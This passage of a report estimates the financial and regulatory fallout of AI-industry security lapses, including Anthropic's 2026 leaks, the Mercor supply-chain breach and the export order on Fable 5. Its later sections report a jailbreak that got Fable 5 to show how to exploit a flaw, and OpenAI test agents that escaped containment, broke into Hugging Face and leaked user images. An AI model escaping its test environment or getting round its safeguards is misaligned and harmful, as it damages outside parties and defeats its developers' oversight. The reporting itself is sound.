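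Publicity could explain part of the difference, since the ChatGPT fault was visible at once and the forum breach stayed hidden for fifteen months. The LLaMA leak suggests that publicity alone is not enough to bring a penalty. It was public within days and involved a far more valuable asset than 1,127 people's billing details, but the only known response from the US government was a letter from two senators. Microsoft's exposure is a less clear case, because the staff messages probably contained personal data but led to no known inquiry. Even where a legal right makes a penalty possible, someone has to consider the harm serious enough to pursue. Companies can also have contractual duties to protect other people's secrets. Lawsuits over personal records returned in 2026 with the breach at the data supplier Mercor.

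One could reasonably argue that none of this matters much, because the fines were too small to change a company's behaviour. Of the roughly 16 million dollars that regulators fined OpenAI in these cases, only 2,829 dollars still stands. Larger companies have also won in court. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's 746 million euro fine within days of the Rome ruling, although the court agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

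Higher revenue raises the maximum fine but may not raise the actual one by enough to matter. At 13 billion dollars a year, roughly OpenAI's revenue in 2025, the 2% ceiling for failing to report a leak would be 260 million dollars. If a regulator again imposed the same fraction of the ceiling as the Garante did, the fine would be

260 million dollars × (0.32 ÷ 19) ≈ 4.4 million dollars

which is about three hours of revenue, as before. A fine of that size could persuade a company to notify the right authorities, because notification costs almost nothing. It would hardly pay for a serious programme to prevent the next leak.

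Cross-Border Data Forum credits the Garante's temporary ban, rather than the fine, with changing OpenAI's conduct. Within weeks, the company published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and introduced age checks. These changes addressed the Garante's complaints about how OpenAI collected and used data. Before the Garante acted, OpenAI had already fixed the bug that exposed the payment details.

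## Anthropic's leaks and the unauthorized use of Mythos, spring 2026

Between 26 March and 21 April 2026, journalists reported three security lapses at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The company had left unpublished files open to anyone, released the source code of one of its most popular products by mistake, and failed to stop outsiders from using Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Almost none of this involved personal data, so the data-protection authorities that had pursued OpenAI had little reason to step in. Any penalty would have to come from customers, investors or politicians.

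### The open file store

The content management system Anthropic uses to publish its website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and Anthropic's staff had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files public. Anyone who knew how to query the system could fetch them without logging in. Nolan (2026) first reported the exposure in Fortune on 26 March, in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*. Fortune had alerted Anthropic earlier that day, and the company had cut off public access to the files before the article appeared.

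Most of the files were discarded images, banners and logos. Others described an invitation-only retreat for the heads of large European companies, and the title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave. The most newsworthy was a draft blog post in which Anthropic described Mythos as its most capable model so far and a serious cybersecurity risk. When Fortune asked, the company confirmed that it was testing the model.

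Anthropic blamed "human error" in the system's configuration. It said the files were early drafts and did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. That seems to have been accurate, but the company still lost control of when and how the public learned about its next model.

### The Claude Code source

Claude Code is a tool Claude uses to write and change software for users. On 31 March Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in a routine update, and the file pointed to an archive of the tool's full source code on the company's own cloud storage. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the developer Chaofan Shou quickly found it. Within hours other people had copied the code, about 500,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files, to GitHub.

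The leak exposed the "harness", the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it may do. The code also contained dozens of finished features that Anthropic had not yet released, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model.

Anthropic called the leak a "release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The company was right that no outsider had broken in, but it had still lost control of its own code. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, said in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) that large companies usually have several checks before a release and that someone appeared to have taken a shortcut. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed its normal safeguards, which is hardly reassuring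 because it means those safeguards missed the mistake. An early version of Claude Code had also exposed its source in February 2025, so Anthropic had a year's warning.

### Outsiders using Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and gave only about 40 organizations access. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) explained that the company feared a public release would put critical infrastructure at risk, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The chosen companies, including Microsoft and Google, were to use it to fix their own products first.

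A handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), one member already had some access through working for an Anthropic contractor, and the group then guessed where the model was located using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies training data. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks.

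Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Mythos "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The users had not copied the weights, so Anthropic, unlike Meta, could still cut them off. But Bloomberg reported they still had access after two weeks, which suggests Anthropic had not noticed them.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought such a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Giving approved researchers access to LLaMA had carried the same risk. Lindner also said, without offering evidence, that China must have got in already if people from a random forum could. California's SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report the episode, since nobody is known to have accessed the weights or been injured.

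### A stricter standard for a safety company

Axios wrote that the Claude Code leak deepened questions about security at Anthropic, which sells itself as the "safety-first" AI lab. *Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026), from IANS, a research firm that advises corporate security teams, called the leak another misstep by a company that had spent years claiming to take risk more seriously than its peers.

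How fair this is depends on what Anthropic had promised. Forgetting a privacy setting on a blog is embarrassing for any company, and Nolan pointed out that Apple had twice leaked its own secrets through its website. Anthropic had never offered its ability to keep product launches secret as a reason to choose Claude. The source code leak is a harder case, because a business that uses Claude Code on its own software relies on Anthropic's release process every time the tool updates.

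The criticism applies most strongly to Mythos. Anthropic gave the model to only a few companies on the assumption that it could keep everyone else out, but outsiders gained access on the day of the announcement. Defending Anthropic by saying that Mythos was less dangerous than advertised would also damage its reputation, because customers who accepted that defence would have to stop believing its warnings. Sam Altman of OpenAI, a direct competitor, called the model's promotion "fear-based marketing".

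### Customers and revenue

Anthropic's revenue grew very fast both before and after the lapses. The table uses figures from the company's funding announcements, the end-of-2025 and April figures that Willison (2026) collected, and The Information's estimate for February.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | $380 billion |
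| End of February 2026 | $19 billion | |
| 6 April 2026 | over $30 billion | |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | $965 billion |

The April figure is too early to show much. It probably reflects sales in March, and for most of that month nobody outside Anthropic knew of any lapse. The useful comparison is between growth up to 6 April and growth afterwards.

In the 37 days from the end of February to 6 April, annualized revenue rose from 19 to 30 billion dollars, or by a factor of 1.58. Had it continued at the same pace, it would have reached

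30 × 1.58^(25/37) ≈ 41 billion dollars on 1 May

30 × 1.58^(51/37) ≈ 56 billion dollars on 27 May

On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) reported that its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion "earlier this month", without giving the date. If that happened on 1 May, the company was $6 billion ahead of its earlier trend, and if it happened on 27 May, it was $9 billion behind. The public figures rule out a collapse, but they are consistent with the lapses costing Anthropic either several billion dollars of annualized revenue or nothing.

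Anthropic may lose less than most companies would when a customer leaves. On 30 March The Information reported that Anthropic's success had led to a "server crunch". A company short of computing power can give a departing customer's share to someone else, so it loses less than the value of the contract.

Claude Code's revenue would be a better test than the whole company's, because Claude Code was the product whose code leaked. In February Anthropic (2026) put the tool's annualized revenue at over $2.5 billion, about 18% of the total, and said businesses accounted for more than half of it. The May announcement gives no separate figure for the tool. Nolan, Axios and IANS named no client that had left or paused its contract over the source code leak, but all three wrote within a week of it, when few businesses would have had time to review a supplier.

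CPO Magazine wrote that the leak had probably done serious damage, coming shortly before a planned stock-market listing. It also noted that Claude was surging in popularity because Anthropic had refused to let the US military use it without restrictions. Claude had recently been the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and that growth could hide any loss of users over the leaks.

### Investors

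Anthropic raised 30 billion dollars in February at a valuation of 380 billion, and 65 billion in May at 965 billion. Subtracting the new money, as with OpenAI's 2024 round, gives

(965 − 65) ÷ 380 = 2.37

The company's value had risen by 137% in three and a half months. Investors in the May round could have read about all three lapses. However, 15 billion of the 65 billion came from earlier commitments by large cloud companies, so that part is little evidence of how those companies viewed the news.

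The lapses could still have reduced Anthropic's valuation by an amount too small to notice. A 1.3% reduction, the average that Maréchal and colleagues found for data breaches at listed companies, would have been about $12 billion, in a period when the valuation rose by $520 billion. Investors did pay less relative to revenue, about $27 per dollar of annualized revenue in February and about $21 in May. But investors commonly pay a lower multiple as a company grows, because it can't keep multiplying its revenue forever, so the drop may not have been a penalty for the lapses.

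Anthropic also went ahead with its plan to go public. On 26 March, the day Fortune published its story about the open files, The Information reported that executives had discussed going public as early as the fourth quarter. In early June, Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing.

### Copies of the code and the mistaken takedown

Competitors could see how Anthropic had built a successful product. Jeff Brown of IANS probably exaggerated when he said that the leaked techniques had taken "years and billions of dollars" to build. Anthropic had opened Claude Code to the general public only in May 2025, and much of what makes it good comes from the Claude models, which did not leak. Outside developers had also worked out parts of the tool's design before March. Axios considered the list of unreleased features more valuable, although it would become less useful to rivals as Anthropic released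 them.

A copied harness also needs a model to run. A developer who connects it to Claude still pays Anthropic to use the model, and Anthropic loses that income only if the developer uses a rival's model instead. Neither Axios nor IANS identified a copy that had taken business from Claude Code, though there had been little time for that to happen. Axios concluded that the leak would not ruin Anthropic.

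The company's attempt to remove the code caused a second embarrassment. It sent GitHub a US copyright notice that named one repository and nearly 100 forks, which are linked copies made by other users. According to Ars Technica, GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories because Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed its copyright to the same extent. TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026) reported that the network also included legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository.

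Anthropic called the wider takedown an accident and withdrew the notice for everything except one repository and 96 forks, TechDefused reported. That left

97 ÷ 8,100 = 1.2%

of the repositories disabled. The people affected were programmers, the group most likely to pay for Claude Code, but the mistake lasted so briefly that any lost sales were probably small. The takedown also failed in its purpose. Within days, developers had rewritten the tool in other programming languages, which kept its design while avoiding the copyright claim.

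### The fall in cybersecurity shares

Shareholders of other companies suffered the clearest financial loss after the open-file exposure. On 27 March, the day after Fortune's report, investors sold shares in cybersecurity firms, apparently because they feared that a model like Mythos could do some of those firms' work. The iShares Cybersecurity ETF, a fund of such shares, dropped 4.5% (Nath, 2026, *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%*). ShareCompare (2026) recorded intraday falls of 8.3% at Tenable and 6.3% at Netskope.

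The whole market fell that day as well, by about 1% according to ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026). With the same one-for-one assumption as for Meta and Microsoft, the fund's abnormal return was

−4.5% − (−1%) = −3.5%

If the fund usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, the figure is −3.0%. Either figure is at least twice an assumed daily noise of 1.5%, so the fall stands out, unlike anything at Meta or Microsoft. CrowdStrike fell about 6%, and its abnormal return was about −5%. It had roughly 250 million shares priced near $400, which made it worth about $100 billion, so its shareholders lost about $5 billion more than the market's movement explains.

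The lapse itself probably did not cause this loss. Investors were reacting to the existence of Mythos, which Anthropic announced twelve days later anyway, and similar falls followed Anthropic's planned announcements. Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026) described the sell-off after Anthropic launched a tool for finding flaws in code on 20 February. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* gave closing prices for a Thursday soon after Anthropic officially announced Mythos.

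| Company | After the February launch (four days) | After the leak, 27 March (one day) | After the Mythos announcement, April (one day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | −17% | −6% | −7.5% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −8.6% | −6% | −3.9% |
| Zscaler | −11% | −6% | −11.4% |

Without the leak, shareholders might have taken the March loss in April instead. The further fall in April is some evidence against this, because the announcement should have moved prices less if investors had fully absorbed the news in March. Analysts at the bank Berenberg doubted that the March news justified much of a fall, since Claude could already help developers find vulnerabilities. Anthropic bore none of these losses and may even have gained some publicity, much as Meta arguably gained from the LLaMA leak.

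### The White House and wider access to Mythos

In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials were worried about misuse. They also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve about 120 organizations without slowing the model for government users, which already included the National Security Agency.

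The Next Web wrote that the unauthorized access had made the government more anxious about expansion. This interpretation is plausible, but officials did not give it as a reason for their objection. The objection delayed wider use by a few weeks at most, since roughly 150 organizations had received access by mid-June, more than Anthropic had planned in April.

### The withdrawal order of 12 June

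The Commerce Department imposed a much harsher measure in June. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a small number of approved partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards against misuse, to the public. Three days later, the department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

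The Commerce Department did not clearly explain its directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China without explaining which of those uses the models made possible.

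Officials gave more detail outside the letter. One told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had found prompts that got around the safeguards. The official said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a similar account in public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

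The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic considered this minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration.

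These explanations do not mention the open files, the Claude Code leak or the forum users who reached Mythos in April. Two reports based on unnamed sources come closer:

- Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how it had got in. Anthropic said that officials had never raised the matter with it.
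- Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* quoted a report by Wired that officials had already quarrelled with Anthropic over giving Mythos to SK Telecom, which they believed had ties to China. The South Korean company denied any such ties. Together with Amazon's finding, the dispute reportedly convinced the White House that it could not trust Anthropic to safeguard its best technology.

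The April intrusion may well have added to that distrust, and Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) mentioned the intrusion alongside the June order. But the reporter drew that connection, and no official is known to have done so. Nobody has linked the forum users to China either. The withdrawal therefore does not count as fallout from the spring lapses.

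One could argue that the jailbreak was itself a security lapse, because Anthropic's safeguards failed to control its model. It was at most a borderline case, since Anthropic kept control of its weights and servers and could repair the safeguards. If it does count, the order is a cost with a date and a stated reason, though its size is uncertain. At 47 billion dollars a year, Anthropic's sales over the roughly 18 days of the withdrawal would have been

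47 billion × 18/365 ≈ 2.3 billion dollars

Customers could still use the older Claude models, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. If the withdrawal reduced sales by 5%, Anthropic lost about $120 million.

Politics may also have made the order harsher than the jailbreak warranted. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not accept the Pentagon's contract terms. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its model was. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) said it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models.

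At a House hearing in July, members of Congress asked about Commerce's use of private letters and its lack of clear rules, according to S&P Global (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told them that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on an evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre had tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

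Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models and significant computing power for testing. The new filter also blocked more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming and passed them to an older model.

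## The Mercor breach and the loss of Meta as a customer, 2026

Files stolen from Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, reportedly helped outsiders guess where to find Anthropic's Mythos model. In early April 2026, days after Mercor confirmed the breach, Meta stopped working with it indefinitely. OpenAI had similarly dropped its analytics supplier Mixpanel, but the value of that contract is unknown. Mercor's revenue and valuation have since become public, so it is possible to estimate what losing Meta may have cost.

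### What Mercor sells

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists as contractors to produce material for training AI models to do professional work. A lawyer might write a realistic contract problem and a scoring guide listing what a good answer must contain. The customer's model then attempts the problem many times, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

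An AI company has to tell Mercor what it wants when it orders such material. An order for a thousand tax problems suggests that the customer's model is weak at tax, and the scoring guides show how the customer judges success. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) explained that rivals can copy a dataset more easily than the method behind it. Mercor worked for several competing AI companies at once, so one break-in could expose secrets from all of them.

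Mercor also has to identify and pay its contractors, so its files included Social Security numbers, passport scans, recorded interviews and facial biometrics (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). Companies in the earlier cases usually lost either personal data or business secrets, but Mercor held both, and the business secrets belonged to its customers.

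### A poisoned software library

The attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's login details. In late March the group published two malicious versions of the library, which collected passwords and access keys from any computer that installed them.

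The malicious versions were online for only about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web, which also put LiteLLM's downloads at 97 million a month. At that rate, 40 minutes would bring

97 million × 40 ÷ (30 × 24 × 60) ≈ 90,000 downloads

Many of those were probably of older, safe versions. Even so, the figure makes Mercor's statement that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected believable.

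Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data and offered it for sale. The data supposedly consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. As with Microsoft's 38 terabytes, the amount of data is a poor measure of the harm.

Mercor confirmed much less than this. Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) that the company acknowledged the LiteLLM attack and said that it had moved promptly to contain it and that outside investigators were at work. It did not answer questions about Lapsus$. Nolan described the reports that customers' projects had leaked as unconfirmed. By July, Lazarus was writing, without that caveat, that the stolen records revealed how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta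 sets up reinforcement learning.

### Meta's pause

Wired first reported Meta's pause, and The Next Web repeated the report on 4 April. OpenAI said it was investigating the breach but did not pause its projects with Mercor. Anthropic made no public comment, and Google was reportedly assessing its exposure.

Meta did not comment publicly on the pause either, as TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* noted. Its motive is therefore an inference, but Wired's reporting and the timing both point clearly to the breach.

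It is unclear how much work Meta had left to pause. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reported in November 2025 that Mercor had told contractors that a large Meta project, codenamed Musen, was ending because of "project scope changes". More than 5,000 people had worked on it at its peak. A Mercor spokesperson called the information inaccurate without saying which part. If the report was right, Meta had cut its spending on Mercor several months before the breach, for reasons unrelated to security.

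Meta may since have returned. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Lazarus in July that all of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies except Tesla were customers, which would include Meta. He also said that every frontier lab had expanded its work with Mercor since the breach. If he was counting Meta as a frontier lab, that would mean it had returned and was spending more than before.

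Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), published a day later, stated in its headline that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. That summer, Mercor told potential investors that its main customers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two younger laboratories, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Meta would probably have been on that list if it had resumed work on a large scale. The most likely explanations, neither of which Meta has confirmed, are that it came back with a small contract or that Foody was using the word "customer" loosely.

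### The contractors' lawsuits

Contractors began suing almost immediately. On 1 April Lisa Gill, of Hawaii, filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California, alleging that weak security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. ComplianceHub, a website for compliance professionals, counted five suits in California and Texas by 7 April, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* cited a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven by 23 April. According to the Journal's report (Bindley, 2026), some workers were also suing Mercor for collecting their data, including screenshots of their computers.

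No judgment or settlement was publicly known by early December 2026. One obstacle for the plaintiffs is an arbitration clause in Mercor's agreement with its workers, according to ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm that has an interest in the point because it is recruiting contractors for individual claims. If the courts enforce the clause, each contractor would have to bring a separate claim before a private arbitrator. That discourages small claims, although thousands of simultaneous arbitrations can be expensive for a company too.

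The California law that probably does not cover the Mixpanel records does cover stolen Social Security numbers. At its rates of roughly 100 to 800 dollars a person, 40,000 people would be owed

40,000 × 100 dollars = 4 million dollars

40,000 × 800 dollars = 32 million dollars

Only California residents can claim these amounts, so the true total would be lower, though contractors who suffered actual fraud could seek more. Mercor could afford either figure. It had forecast an operating profit of $226 million for 2026, according to figures from The Information that the Chinese journalist 董 relayed in *英伟达拟入股AI数据供应商Mercor，后者估值达200亿美元*.

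### Revenue after the breach

The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. That was 70% more than in the whole of 2025, so growth on the first half of 2025 was much higher than 70%. It implies 2025 revenue of about

614 ÷ 1.7 = 361 million dollars

Annualized revenue rose just as steeply. In the table below, the figures for the end of 2025 and October 2026 are estimates by the research firm Sacra, and those for March and June come from Foody.

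| Date | Annualized gross revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $500 million | |
| October 2025 | | $10 billion |
| End of 2025 | $760 million | |
| About March 2026 | $1 billion | |
| June 2026 | $2 billion | |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion | |
| November 2026 | | $20 billion |

The financial documents broadly support Foody's account, though he had an obvious reason to present the company well. If revenue had grown by a steady percentage each month, from an annual rate of $760 million to $2 billion, the company would have brought in about $640 million over the six months, close to the $614 million in the documents.

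These gross figures count everything customers paid. 董 reported that Mercor passes about 60% to 70% of that revenue on to contractors, which leaves the company with roughly $180 million to $250 million for the half-year.

### What Meta's absence could have cost

Meta's share of Mercor's revenue is not public. Had the Musen project's 5,000 people each worked 15 hours a week, with Mercor charging 30 dollars an hour, the project would have been worth

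5,000 × 15 × 30 dollars × 52 ≈ 117 million dollars a year

or nearly a quarter of Mercor's annualized revenue in September 2025. The hours and the rate are guesses, and the project had ended by the time of the breach. A share of 20% in March 2026 is therefore a high assumption, and 5% or 10% seems more likely.

The next table assumes that Mercor's annualized revenue was $1 billion at the time of the breach and that Meta spent nothing from April to June. The middle columns add back three months of Meta's spending at its old level. The last column shows June revenue if Meta's spending had instead grown as fast as that of the other customers, which is $2 billion ÷ (1 − Meta's share).

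| Meta's share (assumed) | First-half revenue without the pause | Growth over all of 2025 | Annualized revenue in June without the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $627 million | 73% | $2.1 billion |
| 10% | $639 million | 77% | $2.2 billion |
| 20% | $664 million | 84% | $2.5 billion |
| Actual figures | $614 million | 70% | $2.0 billion |

On these assumptions, Mercor lost between $12.5 million and $50 million of gross revenue by the end of June. At the highest assumed share, it was also missing $500 million a year of business, though its rapid growth hid the gap.

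If Meta accounted for 10% of Mercor's revenue, Mercor would have lost $25 million in revenue over three months, of which $15 million to $17.5 million would have gone to contractors. The contractors, whose passports and interviews the hackers took, may therefore have lost more from Meta's pause than Mercor did, unless Mercor found them other work.

### The price investors paid

On 10 November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He did not mention the breach. Some of the money went to buying shares from employees, and Riley (2026) noted in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* that the company had not disclosed how much. Depending on that amount, the company's value, excluding new money, had risen by between 93% and 100% in thirteen months.

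However, the price fell sharply relative to revenue. Investors paid about $20 for each dollar of annualized revenue in October 2025 and, using Sacra's estimate, less than $7 in November 2026. Anthropic's ratio fell only from about 27 to 21 between its two rounds of 2026. Mercor had told investors to expect an operating profit of $1.7 billion in 2027. A price of less than twelve times that profit is low for a company growing this fast, so the investors probably did not fully believe the forecast.

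The breach could be part of the reason, but Mercor's dependence on a few large customers is a more obvious one. Makers of AI models supplied 91% of its first-half revenue, and The Information noted the risk of a big one switching to a rival. Investors would have worried about that without any breach. Meta's pause showed them that a large customer could suddenly stop working with Mercor, and they may have increased the discount they apply for depending on so few customers, though no investor has said so publicly.

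### Whether the breach delayed the funding round

The round took longer than expected. On 10 July Dina cited a Bloomberg report that talks were at an early stage and that Mercor said it had at least one term sheet (a written outline of an investment) valuing it at $20 billion. The same day, *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (Nieva, 2026) reported that Mercor was seeking $500 million and expected to close the round by the end of the month. On 20 August, 第一财经's *英伟达拟对其AI数据供应商Mercor进行投资，估值达200亿美元* (2026) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia planned to invest and that General Catalyst, an existing shareholder, was in talks to lead the round. The announcement came more than three months after the expected closing date, and Mercor did not name a lead investor.

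The breach is a weak explanation for the delay. It had been public since the end of March, so whoever offered the July term sheet already knew about it. Investors who discover a new problem would normally ask for a lower price or withdraw, but the price held at $20 billion and the amount raised grew by half. Bringing in Nvidia and arranging the employee sale would have taken time anyway, since US rules require a tender offer to stay open for at least twenty business days. Mercor may also have completed the deal in the summer and announced it later, which would explain why the price stayed the same between July and November while annualized revenue rose by about half.

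A few documents could settle the matter. US companies that sell shares privately usually file a notice called a Form D, which gives the date of the first sale. If that date fell in August, the delay was mostly in announcing the deal. If it fell in November, drafts of the agreement would be more useful, because investors worried about the breach would probably have demanded the forensic report before paying, or set money aside for the lawsuits. Evidence that Mercor postponed a fundraising round planned for April would be stronger still, but none has emerged.

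### Why a supplier is easier to punish

Meta could stop buying from Mercor far more easily than most businesses can stop using a leading AI model. A buyer does better by leaving when

p × L > S

where p is the chance of another breach, L is what the buyer would lose in it and S is the cost of switching. For Meta, L was large because its own training methods were in the files. A company using Claude Code lost nothing directly when Anthropic leaked the tool's source code, since the code was Anthropic's. Leaving could not recover what the hackers had already taken from Mercor, but pausing kept new secrets out of its systems until Meta knew whether they were safe.

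Switching suppliers was also easy for Meta. AI companies buy training data project by project, often from several suppliers at once. Nvidia, for example, uses Mercor's competitors Turing and Scale AI, has its own data team and relies heavily on AI-generated data. Scale was a particularly convenient alternative for Meta, which had paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in June 2025. By contrast, a business that has built its software around one AI model has to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests to switch, and may end up with a worse model.

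The behaviour of Mercor's other customers counts against this argument. OpenAI also had secrets at stake but did not pause its work, and there are no reports that Anthropic or Google left. Lazarus suggested that the laboratories may have had no other supplier that could work at this volume. Scale AI was a poor alternative for Meta's rivals because Meta owned nearly half of it, and OpenAI had wound down its work with Scale AI soon after Meta bought that stake. So S was probably much higher for OpenAI than for Meta, even though both were buying the same service. Mercor's market position kept most of its customers from leaving, much as having a leading model helps an AI company keep its customers.

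Demand for Mercor's services has continued to grow. Nvidia paid it tens of millions of dollars in a single quarter, according to 董, and then invested in the November round. Nvidia was using the data for Nemotron, a family of models whose weights it publishes, so it may have had less to fear from a leak than a company with closed models. On 30 November The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia in 2027 and was seeking Chinese model developers as customers.

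## Break-ins by AI agents under test, July to December 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had itself been the victim in 2023, when an intruder entered its staff forum. OpenAI lost computing power and research time because of the July break-in, mostly through its own decisions, and state and federal investigators became involved.

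### The Hugging Face intrusion and later cases

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible.

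The public therefore learned of OpenAI's role eight days after the intrusion ended, compared with more than a year for the forum breach. Silence would have been much riskier this time because Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

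The episode was a security lapse because OpenAI failed to keep its agents under its control, although no outsider had broken into the company and it reported no effect on its customers' data. As in a leak, something meant to stay inside the company got out. But when weights or research notes leak, the company loses its own secrets, whereas an escaped agent can damage a business that never dealt with the company.

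Anthropic checked its own tests after the Hugging Face news and found three unrelated incidents, and Meta also disclosed a case. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI's case was the only one in which a model had escaped a closed test. In the others, the company had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake.

In late September Axios listed a breach of an Australian government website, attempts to hack other sites, and 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents had leaked online. It also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. These included failed attempts and tests in which researchers wanted the models to misbehave, so the figure is not a count of break-ins, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI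 training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 23 October that OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which is a better guide to how many outsiders were affected.

### The cost of the investigation

OpenAI gave a rare public measure of its clean-up effort at a security conference in early August. Its staff said they had used 3 million GPU-hours to find out what the agents had done, mostly by having AI models read through more than 7 billion log entries. Three experts in AI infrastructure put the value of that computing at between 4 and 15 million dollars, as Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported. The range depends on which chips OpenAI used:

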